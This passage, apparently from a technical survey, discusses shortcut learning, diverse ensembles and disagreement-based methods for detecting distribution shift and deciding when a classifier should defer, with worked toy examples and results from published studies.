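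Simplicity bias can even make a model less accurate. Shah and colleagues added noise to the one-cut feature so that it allowed at most 95 per cent accuracy, while the complex features still allowed 100 per cent. Even so, fully connected networks of six sizes used only the noisy feature. They scored between 94.0 and 94.9 per cent on ordinary test data, although the researchers tried 180 combinations of training settings for each size. An analyst who compares each network with the best one in the pool, as Apicella and colleagues do, would call all six near-optimal. But they are all at least five points less accurate than the best rule in the model class.

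Ensembles did not help in that situation. In a version with more noise, a model that relied on the simple feature could reach at most 75 per cent accuracy. Single networks scored about 75 per cent, and so did ensembles of three, five and ten independently trained networks, because all the networks misclassified the same examples. A system that flagged errors only when these networks disagreed would have missed most of them.

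### Repeated runs on images

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, made each picture from four smaller images, one each from datasets of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and colour photographs (CIFAR-10). In the training pictures, each of the four predicted the label. They trained 32 networks that differed only in their seed and repeated this five times. To test whether a network used a particular image, they randomised the other three. The table gives the accuracy of the best of the 32 networks on each test, and the accuracy that the same kind of network reached when only the tested image was informative during training.

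| Informative image in the test | Best of 32 seeds | Trained with only this image informative |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 77.4% |
| Colour photograph | 50.1% | 68.7% |

All the networks used the digit, and even the best was at chance, or barely above it, on the other three images. But the last column shows that narrow search does not fully explain this. A network of this kind that used only the colour photograph would score about 69 per cent on ordinary test data, compared with 99.7 per cent for one that used the digit, so it would fall outside the Rashomon set at any reasonable tolerance. If the photograph were the causal feature, the developer would also have a structural conflict, at least for this simple architecture. Shah and colleagues' artificial data is cleaner evidence of narrow search, because the ignored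 features allowed perfect accuracy.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested equally predictive features, using drawings of simple objects that varied in colour, shape, scale and orientation. In the training data these features always changed together, so any one of them was enough to determine which of three classes an object belonged to. The test data contained every combination of the features. A network that goes only by colour scores 100 per cent on the test data if the labels follow colour, and 33 per cent if they follow any other feature.

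Scimeca and colleagues trained three architectures from ten random initialisations each, and all three relied mainly on colour. A fully connected network and a vision transformer used almost nothing else, while a convolutional network also used some scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out, scale took its place. The preferences were weaker on photographs of faces. The networks tended to use ethnicity, then gender, then age, but these features did not fully explain their accuracy. The researchers suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled feature. Varying ethnicity, gender and age one at a time would not reveal such a feature, even if every network relied on it.

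### Why training finds the simple rule

Scimeca and colleagues trained networks to classify by orientation, using data that covered all combinations of the features and was labeled by orientation. These networks also fit the original training data, in which all the features agree, so they belong to the Rashomon set for that data. Training on the original data hardly ever produces such networks.

To test how stable each solution was, they moved a trained network's weights by a random amount and retrained it on the original data. Colour classifiers went back to using colour even after large moves. Shape, scale and orientation classifiers were more likely to become colour classifiers the further their weights were moved. They also joined a colour solution to an orientation solution by a curved path through weight space along which the training loss stayed near zero. Most networks along this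 path classified by colour, which suggests that colour solutions take up much more of the Rashomon set than orientation solutions do. A pool of networks trained from random seeds will therefore mostly contain colour solutions, whichever feature is causal.

Their explanation uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. According to earlier theoretical work, the probability that a network with random weights computes a function f is at most about

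2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the complexity of f, and a > 0 and b are constants that do not depend on f. The limit thus falls exponentially as complexity rises. Kolmogorov complexity is impossible to compute, so Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest network that could learn the labels with less than one per cent training error. It needed about 1,200 weights for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape. For orientation, even 273,000 were not enough. This is the same order in which networks preferred the features, although four features is a small sample and would line up by chance one time in 24.

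Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on data with one simple and one more complex predictive feature, relies almost entirely on the simple one. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended this to a broad family of datasets in which the features are independent within each class. If exactly one feature can separate the classes with a single threshold, the trained network depends only on that feature, however many others could also classify the data perfectly. Their theorem applies to infinitely wide networks whose training converges, and they have not extended it to deeper networks.

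The pattern also holds for larger pools. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained an ensemble of 100 convolutional networks on each of three datasets, with nothing to encourage diversity. All 100 relied mainly on colour in the drawings, ethnicity in one set of faces and pale skin in the other. If a training procedure produced a model that relied on another feature in three per cent of runs, the chance of seeing none in 100 runs would be about five per cent. So such models are rare under this procedure, but their rarity does not make them less compatible with the data.

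### When different seeds find different features

When Shah and colleagues made all the features equally simple by giving each one five bands, networks trained from different seeds relied on different features. Ensembles of five and ten networks improved accuracy by about 15 and 20 per cent respectively. The individual networks had too little training data to do well alone, so averaging also removed some of their separate errors.

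*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) varied the difficulty of the spurious feature. Murali, Puli and colleagues stacked two images, one causal and one spurious, and trained a standard network, ResNet-18, four times on each combination. They measured difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers after which the network's provisional answer no longer changes. The last column gives accuracy, with its spread over the four runs, after they blanked out the spurious image.

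| Causal image (depth) | Spurious image (depth) | Accuracy from the causal image alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Colour photograph (6.8) | 99.0 ± 0.3% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Handwritten digit (2.2) | 50.8 ± 3.0% |
| Japanese character (5.0) | Colour photograph (6.8) | 98.3 ± 1.1% |
| Japanese character (5.0) | Handwritten digit (2.2) | 50.5 ± 2.6% |
| Handwritten digit (2.2) | Colour photograph (6.8) | 99.5 ± 0.7% |
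| Handwritten digit (2.2) | Character with a white patch (1.1) | 68.8 ± 20.0% |

All six combinations gave about 99 to 100 per cent accuracy on ordinary test data. When the spurious image was harder, every run used the causal one. The networks' bias towards easier features led them to the causal image in the first row and the spurious image in the second, and in both rows the runs agreed with one another. The runs differed widely only in the last row, where the spurious image was easier but the gap in depth was smallest. Three such pairs with four runs each are weak evidence, but they fit the result from the features with five bands. Runs with different seeds tend to disagree when the competing features are about equally easy to learn, and to agree when one is much easier.

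The variation in HANS scores between BERT runs may be partly due to pretraining. Morwani and colleagues note that pretrained models have already learned many features, but that fine-tuning may not use them all. If both word overlap and sentence structure are available when fine-tuning starts, small random differences could determine which one a run relies on. This is only a guess, and it does not explain why all the runs failed on passive sentences.

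Which features are easy to learn also depends on the architecture. For example, a convolutional network could not have used location to distinguish the stars from the moons, and Murali and colleagues describe a similar case. Mixing architectures can therefore add disagreement, as long as they differ in which features they learn easily.

### Shared errors among language models

Language models can make correlated errors even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that two models both got wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, the models chose the same wrong answer substantially more often than the one-third of the time expected from random guessing. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. *Great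 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Its measure corrects for the agreement expected by chance, since two accurate models often agree because both are right. Language models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. A second model is therefore a doubtful substitute for a person when a system defers a decision.

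When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In the October 2026 benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so on about 14 per cent of the questions the vote was wrong although some model had the right answer.

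Those numbers are better for deferral than for voting. All 15 models were wrong together on only 1.6 per cent of the questions, so a system that answered only when they were unanimous would have been wrong on at most that share. This would reduce coverage, because one weak model is enough to force a deferral, and it would require someone who can answer the deferred questions.

The toy rules have only two possible answers, so two rules that are both wrong always agree, and their rate of agreement when both are wrong can't distinguish one pair of rules from another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. On equal numbers of the two kinds of toy conflict input, this gives 1 for two copies of the background rule, 0.5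 for "background" and "either", and 0 for "both" and "either", which are never wrong on the same picture. Two independent models that each get 20 per cent of questions wrong, choosing at random among three wrong options when they do, would score about 0.04.

Some of the apparent structure in language-model errors is an artefact of testing. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) examined whether models tend to get certain questions right or wrong together, which might indicate shared missing knowledge. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. Most of the remaining structure came from that model and from two pairs of near-duplicate models. A letter preference could also inflate how often models choose the same wrong answer, which is a separate question. Studies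 of shared errors should therefore rotate the answer options and leave out near-duplicate models.

It is also unclear which mechanism causes the shared errors. If a misconception is common in the text all the models learned from, repeating it may be the best prediction of that text, which would be a structural conflict. The Colombian benchmark's finding that shared errors often involve an attractive wrong option would fit this explanation. Models from one company usually share both training text and training methods, so their higher agreement could also come from a narrow search.

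### Why disagreement is stronger evidence than agreement

Two near-optimal models that give different answers to an input are enough to show that the data did not determine the answer, at least within the chosen model class and tolerance. This holds however the developer found the models. The tolerance matters in the toy problem with four pictures labelled by background, where the models disagree at ε = 2 per cent only because the developer accepts rules that contradict two training labels.

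Near-optimal models can agree even when the data do not settle the matter, because the models a developer compares are only a sample of the Rashomon set. Shah and colleagues' networks agreed although other perfect rules existed. Even if a developer could check the whole set and found no disagreement, this would show only that the training data favour one answer, which could still be wrong. In the toy problem with four misleading labels, the whole set agrees at ε = 1 per cent and is wrong on every conflict input. When two models disagree, at least one of them must make errors, but when they agree, both may still be wrong.

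A developer who suspects a particular feature can find out which problem caused the agreement by hiding that feature and training again, as D'Amour and colleagues did with the time of day. When the background is hidden, the training error stays at zero in the original toy problem but rises to 4 per cent with the four misleading labels. If the search was too narrow, methods that force models to differ during training can help. If the conflict is structural, those methods can recover the shape rule only if the developer accepts the extra 4 per cent error or corrects the labels.

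## Training models to fit the data alike and differ on new inputs

When backgrounds are easier to learn than shapes, simplicity bias can lead training to the background rule with every seed. A developer who wants the shape rule in the pool can change the training objective so that each new model must fit the labelled pictures and differ from the other models. Methods for this vary in where they measure the difference and what extra data they need.

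### Disagreement on unlabelled inputs

D-BAT, short for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training, needs the labelled training data and a set of unlabelled inputs from a different distribution. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the models one after another:

1. Train a model h₁ in the usual way.
2. Train h₂ on the same labelled data, but add a penalty for agreeing with h₁ on the unlabelled inputs.
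3. To get more models, repeat step 2 and penalise agreement with every earlier model.

With two labels, the penalty on an unlabelled input x is

A(x) = −log[ p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0) ],

where p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ gives to label 0, and so on. The sum in brackets is the probability that the two models give different labels if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. Training h₂ then minimises

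training loss + α × average of A(x) over the unlabelled inputs,

where α sets the weight of disagreement against fit.

In the toy problem, suppose h₁ is the background rule, every model gives its chosen label a probability of 0.99, and the unlabelled pictures are conflict inputs, half of each kind. The penalty is then 3.92 for a second copy of the background rule, 1.97 for "both" or "either", and 0.02 for the shape rule. All four fit the training pictures equally well, so the shape rule has the lowest total loss for any positive α. Pagliardini and colleagues prove the same result for two bits that always equal the label in training. Their proof needs unlabelled pictures of both kinds. If all the pictures had shape 1 and background 0, "either" would disagree with the background rule as often as the shape rule does, so the two would have the same penalty.

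D-BAT can also learn the shape rule when some training labels contradict it. In the version with four conflict inputs labelled by background, the shape rule's four errors raise its training loss from 0.01 to 0.19. If α is above about 0.05, the shape rule's smaller penalty outweighs this increase, and it again has the lowest total loss. A developer who sets α that high accepts the four errors without any evidence that the labels are wrong.

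The table gives accuracy on shifted test data, in per cent.

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit above a piece of clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Digit above a car or truck | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
| Land birds and water birds | 86.0 | 88.7 | not tested |
| Cancer in tissue images, new hospital | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |

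In the first two tasks, the digit and the lower image both predict the label perfectly in training, but only the lower image does in the test. Ordinary networks follow the digit and score at or near chance. The other unlabelled data for these two tasks showed different kinds of clothing or object below the digit, and the data for the cancer task came from a different hospital. On Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in several visual styles, accuracy rose only from 50.4 to 51.1 per cent, which is within the variation between runs.

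These figures are for the better model in each pair, which Pagliardini and colleagues chose by its accuracy on labelled validation data. In the artificial tasks, that data included conflict inputs, so choosing the model required some labels of the kind the training data lacked. At most one model in each pair can have avoided the shortcut, because h₁ comes from ordinary training.

There is less evidence about how much this training lowers ordinary accuracy. In an experiment with five classes of CIFAR-10, ensembles of four D-BAT models scored 91.2 per cent, against 92 per cent for ordinary ensembles. On images from a different dataset, the ordinary ensembles often gave their answer a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7.

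A large network can satisfy the penalty without learning a new feature. Suppose every unlabelled picture has a date stamp and no training picture does. The rule "follow the background, but reverse the answer if there is a date stamp" fits all 100 training pictures and contradicts h₁ on every unlabelled one without using shape. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the training data from the unlabelled data is easier than learning another feature. They used values of α from 1 down to one millionth, with smaller values for larger networks, which learn such rules more easily.

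### Penalising similar gradients

Teney and colleagues use no unlabelled data in training. They train many small classifiers side by side and compare their input gradients, which show how strongly each model's top score responds to a small change in each part of the input. The objective is

Σᵢ (training loss of model i) + λ × Σ ∇gᵢ(x)·∇gⱼ(x),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of models and all training examples, and λ sets its weight. The dot product is large when two models respond to the same parts of the input in the same way. For linear models of the toy problem, it is 1 for two copies of the pure background model, and 0 for a background model paired with a shape model. The training labels fix the models' answers at the training examples, but different gradients make the answers diverge as inputs move away from them.

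Teney and colleagues tested this on their pictures made of four smaller images, where 32 ordinary runs had all used the handwritten digit. With the penalty, the best of 32 models for each image reached 81.8 per cent accuracy on the house number, 69.2 per cent on the clothing and 61.1 per cent on the photograph of a car or truck. All five repetitions produced models for each of the four images. The paper does not give the share of models that relied on an image other than the digit, but more models relied on the digit and the clothing than on the other two images.

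The penalty reduces accuracy substantially, from 99.7 to 95.6 per cent for the best digit model. The models that specialised in the car or truck were probably far outside the Rashomon set, since even a network trained on that image alone is much less accurate. A developer with a structural conflict may need such models, but can't decide which to keep from the penalty alone.

The gain was smaller on photographs of people doing six activities, where the training and test pictures show different places. The accuracy of the best of 64 models improved from 64.9 to 67.1 per cent. Teney and colleagues chose both λ and the best model by accuracy on the shifted test pictures, so these results show what a developer could achieve with perfect selection. They argue that extra information about the shift is always necessary, and that their method only postpones the need for it until someone chooses a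 model.

Models with different gradients can still rely on the same feature. If one model used the left half of the background and another used the right half, their gradients would have a dot product of zero although both models depended on the background. Pagliardini and colleagues tried the penalty with two classifiers on pictures of two stacked digits, and the classifiers either lost accuracy or hardly learned the harder digit. The researchers add that the method might need more classifiers, since Teney and colleagues used up to 96.

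The two groups also disagree about whether to train the models one after another or together. Teney and colleagues found that models trained one after another differed only slightly, for example by using another pixel of the same digit. Pagliardini and colleagues found that training them together was unstable. Training them together could also miss the simplest rule, which may be the right one.

### Unlabelled images from a generator

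Collecting unlabelled data in which the features do not always change together can be expensive or impossible. Scimeca and colleagues instead generate it with a diffusion model, which learns to produce images by removing noise step by step. They train this model on the same images as the classifiers. The features always change together in those images, but the model still produces some new combinations, such as a heart in a colour that hearts never had in training.

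With too little training, the generator makes many new combinations but poor images, and with too much, it reproduces the combinations in the training data. Scimeca and colleagues therefore use images from the stage in between. To find that stage for the drawings, they counted new combinations with a classifier trained on every combination. A developer with only the original data could not build that classifier.

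They then train 100 networks on the real pictures, adding a term that rewards different answers on 3,000 generated ones. They try five such terms, including the distance between each model's answer and the ensemble average. For each dataset, the table shows the term that moved the most models away from the shortcut, with either real or generated unlabelled images. The accuracy is the ensemble's average on pictures in which the features still change together.

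| Dataset and shortcut | Unlabelled images | Models that left the shortcut | Average accuracy | Accuracy without the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings, colour | Real | 16% | 73% | 100% |
| Drawings, colour | Generated | 11% | 79% | 100% |
| Faces (UTKFace), ethnicity | Real | 38% | 85% | 92% |
| Faces (UTKFace), ethnicity | Generated | 23% | 82% | 92% |
| Faces (CelebA), pale skin | Real | 14% | 72% | 86% |
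| Faces (CelebA), pale skin | Generated | 9% | 65% | 86% |

Gentler terms kept more accuracy but moved fewer models away from the shortcut. On CelebA, one of these terms caused no loss of accuracy when used with generated images, but all 100 networks kept using pale skin. In an earlier version of the experiments, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) moved as many as 46 per cent of the models away from ethnicity. The models' average accuracy fell from 93 to 59 per cent on a two-class task, where guessing gives 50.

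The averages do not show whether the models that avoid the shortcut still fit the data. Scimeca and colleagues count a model as using a feature if it scores higher on that feature's test set than on the others. A poor model that does slightly better on scale than on colour therefore counts as not using colour. To judge whether a system contains several good explanations, we need the share of models that avoid the shortcut and stay within the tolerance. The table gives only an upper limit on that share.

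### Disagreement as a test of one model

The same search can test a model that is already in use. The developer looks for the model that fits the training data but disagrees with the current one on the most new inputs. If even that model disagrees on only a few, the current model cannot be wrong on many, provided that the right rule is among the candidates.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, turn this into a bound on error. The disagreement discrepancy of two models is the share of new inputs on which they disagree, minus the share of training inputs on which they disagree. If one of the two "models" is the true labelling, the discrepancy is exactly the rise in the other's error from the old data to the new. The true labels of the new inputs are unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic, a rival classifier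 that makes the discrepancy as large as possible. If the true labelling has no larger discrepancy than the critic, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on old data + discrepancy with the critic + √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm)),

where the error and the discrepancy come from samples of n old, labelled inputs and m new, unlabelled ones.

Suppose the toy developer uses the background rule, and 20 of 100 new pictures are conflict inputs. The best critic is the shape rule, which disagrees with the background rule on 20 per cent of the new pictures and none of the old ones. The last term is 27 points at 95 per cent confidence, so the bound is 47 per cent. With 10,000 old and 10,000 new pictures in the same proportions, the bound falls to about 23 per cent, close to the true error of 20. If the developer had used the shape rule, which makes no errors, the critic would be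 the background rule and the bound would be the same, because it measures how wrong the model could be.

The critic is useful even under structural conflict. With the four pictures labelled by background, a pool limited to ε = 1 per cent contains only the background rule and shows no disagreement. The critic has no such limit, so it can use the shape rule, which disagrees with the background rule on 20 per cent of the new pictures and 4 per cent of the old ones, a discrepancy of 16 points. Leaving sampling error aside, the bound is 16 per cent and the true error is 20 per cent. The 4-point gap equals the share of misleading labels, but the bound still reveals a risk that the pool does not.

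Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on many image datasets. They report that it held in effectively all cases and stayed informative even when accuracy dropped by up to 70 per cent. The few violations occurred with one type of learned representation. Earlier methods estimated accuracy well on average but tended to overestimate it, especially under large shifts. Apart from sampling error, however, the bound holds exactly when the assumption about the critic does, so a developer cannot fully check the assumption without labels for the new data.

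Detectron, by Ginsberg and colleagues, uses the search to detect harmful shift. It trains classifiers to match the current model on the training data and disagree with it on a batch of new inputs, then does the same with a batch of ordinary held-out data. Much more disagreement on the new batch is a sign of harmful shift. In the toy problem, no perfect rule can disagree with the background rule on ordinary held-out pictures, so a single conflict input in the new batch is enough to raise disagreement above the held-out level. Detectron would also flag the batch if the current model were the shape rule.

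### Can disagreement always be manufactured?

A flexible enough model class contains a model for every possible labelling of the new inputs. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that n new inputs and q classes give qⁿ labellings, and that the training data rule out none of them. So for any new input, some model fits the training data perfectly but labels that input differently from the current model. A system that defers whenever it can find such a model will defer on every new input.

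In the toy problem, for example, a third bit could record the date stamp, which is 0 in every training picture and 1 in every new one. Of the 256 rules on three bits, 64 fit the training data, and on every new picture half of those 64 give 1 and half give 0. They disagree even on the 80 new pictures in which shape and background match, so coverage falls from 80 per cent to zero.

A diverse pool isn't guaranteed to contain a good model either. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for n new inputs with two possible labels, there is a set of 2n − 1 models in which any two agree on at most half of the inputs, yet none is right on more than half. The toy problem contains such a set for n = 2, with one conflict input of each kind. The background rule is wrong on both inputs, and the "both" and "either" rules are each right on a different one, so no two of the three rules agree on more than one input.

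With three or more classes, such a pool can still be useful, because averaging can cancel the models' errors. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a brown dog on grass. The grass leads one model to score dog, cow and camel at 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The brown fur leads another to score them at 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The average is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the combination correctly picks the dog.

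One reply to the objection is to restrict the class. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only linear critics that use the network's learned features or its output scores. They argue that if every reasonably simple rule that fits the old data implies a low error on the new data, the error is more likely to be low than the true rule is to be very complex. In the toy problem with the date stamp, allowing only rules with at most one question leaves the shape and background rules, and coverage returns to 80 per cent. However, the system will miss any error that only a more complex rule would expose.

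A tighter fit to the training data does not help by itself, since all 64 rules in the date-stamp example fit perfectly. Detectron's comparison with ordinary data removes the disagreement that a flexible learner can produce on any batch, but not disagreement that depends on recognising the new batch. In the date-stamp example, the test would flag the new pictures even if none of them were conflict inputs.

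In practice, training doesn't pick models at random from all those that fit. Benoit and colleagues found that the additional models from D-BAT and from DivDis, a related method that makes the models' answers statistically independent, were still of a kind that the network learns easily. This makes the methods usable, but it also makes their results depend heavily on the network. Across combinations of architecture and pretraining, the second-best choice scored 10 to 20 points below the best, and no choice was best on both datasets. Adding models did not close the gap. On a version of the bird task in which the background always matched the label in training, the second-best network for D-BAT scored 57.1 per cent in the worst group with any number of models from two to five.

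The choice of unlabelled data matters as much. Benoit and colleagues describe it by the spurious ratio, the share of unlabelled inputs on which the spurious rule is right. If the shape and background bits match in 80 of 100 unlabelled toy pictures, the ratio is 0.8. The shape rule then contradicts the background rule on only 20 pictures, while the date-stamp rule contradicts it on all 100. D-BAT therefore favours the date-stamp rule, which is right on only 20. At a ratio of 0, the shape and date-stamp rules give the same answers.

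Experiments with images of digits stacked on vehicles fit this pattern. D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 points at other ratios. Near a ratio of 1, both methods scored at chance because the two features almost always agreed in the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues suggest mixing the two methods' penalties according to an estimate of the ratio, or collecting unlabelled data with a chosen ratio. Both suggestions require the developer to know something about which feature is spurious, but these methods are most needed when nobody knows that.

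The best choice of network also depends on the unlabelled data, and vice versa. Benoit and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes and built training data in which two misleading rules always agreed with the true one. A simple fully connected network learns one of these rules more easily, and ResNet-18 the other. The labelled data stayed the same while the unlabelled images varied. When the unlabelled images always contradicted the fully connected network's rule and were neutral with respect to the other, D-BAT reached 89.2 per cent accuracy with that network and 56.7 with ResNet-18. When they always contradicted ResNet-18's rule instead, the figures were 55.4 and 77.0.

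## What can be proved about deferring when models disagree

A flexible enough class can always contain a model that disagrees with the others, so a useful theorem about deferral has to limit both the errors on the inputs the system answers and the number of inputs on which it defers. Most of the theorems below assume that one rule in the class is right about every input, so this rule is always in the version space.

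### Answering only where every perfect rule agrees

The simplest policy, already used on the toy pictures, is to answer where the whole version space agrees and defer everywhere else. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) prove in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that these answers are never wrong. The true rule makes no errors on the training data, so it belongs to the version space, and where all the rules there give the same answer, the true rule gives it too. The argument applies to each input separately and doesn't depend on where the input came from, so it also covers shifted data.

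No policy with the same certainty can answer more inputs than one that defers only when perfect rules disagree. If a system answers an input on which two perfect rules disagree, one of those rules contradicts its answer. That rule could be the true one, because both fit everything the system has seen.

The next question is how often the system answers. For a class with |F| rules, |X| possible inputs and m training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the coverage is at least

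1 − (1/m) × [ ln 2 × min(|F|, |X|) + ln(1/δ) ].

The toy problem has 16 rules and four possible pictures, so 100 examples guarantee coverage of at least 94 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This guarantee holds only for new inputs from the training distribution. On shifted data, coverage can fall to zero, although the system still makes no errors.

A developer can apply the policy without listing the version space. For linear classifiers, the program adds the new input to the training set with the label 1 and checks whether a straight boundary still separates the two classes, then repeats the check with the label 0 instead. If a boundary exists in both cases, two classifiers that fit the training data perfectly disagree about the input, so the system defers.

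With infinitely many rules, the system may defer on everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example with linear classifiers in which the inputs lie on two circular arcs, one for each class, that bulge towards each other. The perfect classifiers agree inside the polygon that joins the training points on an arc, but the arc touches this polygon only at those points. A new input therefore almost never falls where the classifiers agree, and coverage is zero however many examples the developer collects. But El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove a coverage guarantee for linear classifiers when the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions.

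Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, point out that a system that defers whenever perfectly fitting rules disagree can defer on every new item, even when the rules are very simple and the data distribution has not shifted. Suppose a factory checks items by serial number. The class contains the rule "no item is faulty" and, for each serial number, the rule "only this item is faulty". All 100 training items are sound. For every new item, one rule that fits the training data perfectly gives "faulty" and the rest give "sound", so the system defers on all of them.

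### Learning one input at a time

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, study a learner that receives inputs one by one, possibly from an adversary. For each input, the learner either answers or replies "I don't know" and is then shown the correct label. A single wrong answer makes the whole run fail, and the number of "I don't know" replies must stay within a fixed limit.

For a finite class with noise-free labels, the learner can keep a list of every rule that fits the labels so far. It answers when the rules agree and asks for the label when they don't. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so a class of |H| rules needs at most |H| − 1 questions. By this bound, the four rules left after the toy training set need at most three questions, but two are enough, one for each kind of conflict input.

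The limit can be small even when there are many possible inputs. In an example from the same paper, one regular at a bar starts a fight whenever he is there without a certain peacemaker. With 20 regulars there are about a million possible groups but only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker. The learner therefore predicts fights without error after at most 379 questions.

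The learner can also answer for inputs unlike any it has seen. Suppose the cost of a road is a weighted sum of three known features and the weights are unknown. After seeing that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1, the learner can work out that a road with (0, 1, 1) costs 2, since all the weights that fit the first two roads give that cost. It still has to ask about (0, 0, 1).

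Some simple classes are much harder, such as rules that give 1 exactly when certain of n yes-or-no features are all 1. A learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes learning the rule. According to Li and colleagues, a learner that may never be wrong can need a number of questions that grows in proportion to 2^(n/2), a quantity that is about a million for 40 features.

### Rejectron

The policy of full agreement is wasteful because a single dissenting rule causes a deferral, even if that rule disagrees with the others almost nowhere else. In the factory, no rule contradicts the answer "sound" on more than one item. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) presents Rejectron, an algorithm that defers only where a rival rule disagrees with the model on many new inputs at once. It needs n labelled training examples, n unlabelled new inputs and a tolerance ε for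 errors.

1. Train a model h on the labelled examples.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on all the training inputs, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most new inputs.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the new inputs, defer wherever c and h disagree. Then return to step 2 with the inputs that remain.
4. Otherwise, stop and let h answer the remaining inputs.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

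The search in step 2 resembles the search for a critic in Rosenfeld and Garg's error bound, and ordinary training can perform it. The developer builds a dataset with n + 1 copies of each training input, labeled with h's answer, and one copy of each remaining new input, labeled with the opposite answer. A rule that contradicts h on even one training input makes at least n + 1 errors, more than it could avoid on all the new inputs. The rule with the fewest errors therefore agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with it on as many new inputs as possible.

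Suppose the developer in the toy example uses the background rule, and ten of 100 new pictures are conflict inputs. The shape rule disagrees with the background rule on those ten, a share of 0.10. This exceeds ε = 0.05, so Rejectron defers on them. In the next round, no perfect rule disagrees with the background rule on any of the other 90 pictures, so the algorithm stops and the system answers all 90 correctly.

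The proof that errors stay below ε treats the true rule as one of the possible rivals to h. The true rule agrees with h on the training inputs because both are perfect there. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the new inputs it still answers, the true rule would disagree with h on more than that share, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

Goldwasser and colleagues also limit unnecessary deferrals. Rejectron never defers on a training input, and inputs from the same distribution resemble the training inputs, so it rarely defers on those either. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of errors among the new inputs and the share of deferrals on ordinary inputs are both at most

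ε* = √((2d/n) × log₂ 2n) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ),

if the developer sets ε to this value. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible combination. All 16 toy rules together can label the four possible pictures in any way, so d = 4.

The square root makes this guarantee weak for moderate samples. For the toy problem with n = 10,000 and 95 per cent confidence, ε* is 0.107. The shape rule's disagreement of 0.10 is below that, so Rejectron would stop at once and let the background rule answer every conflict input. The guarantee still holds, since an error rate of 10 per cent is within the limit. With n = 100,000, ε* is about 0.04, so the system defers on the conflict inputs. A developer can choose an ε smaller than ε*, but then the guarantee allows more deferrals on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser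 and colleagues prove that, for some classes, no algorithm can bring the sum of errors and unnecessary deferrals below an amount proportional to √(d/n).

The guarantee depends on the unlabelled inputs. In the factory, "no item is faulty" can be wrong about only one new item in 100, so at ε = 0.05 the system answers for all of them. If an adversary finds that item and submits it 30 times, the rival rule for it disagrees on 30 per cent of the batch, and Rejectron defers on the copies. A system that decides on each input without looking at the others would treat the thirtieth copy like the first. Goldwasser and colleagues note that without unlabelled test inputs, no guarantee for arbitrary shifts is possible, even for very simple classes such as intervals on a line.

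### Min-max abstention

Kalai and Kanade improve on Rejectron by assigning a cost to deferrals and minimising the total loss. An error costs 1 and a deferral costs α, a number between 0 and 1. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the new inputs and aᵢ the probability that the system defers on xᵢ. If a rule g were the true one, the average loss of the trained model h would be

L(g, a) = (1/n) × Σᵢ ( aᵢα + (1 − aᵢ) × 1[g(xᵢ) ≠ h(xᵢ)] ).

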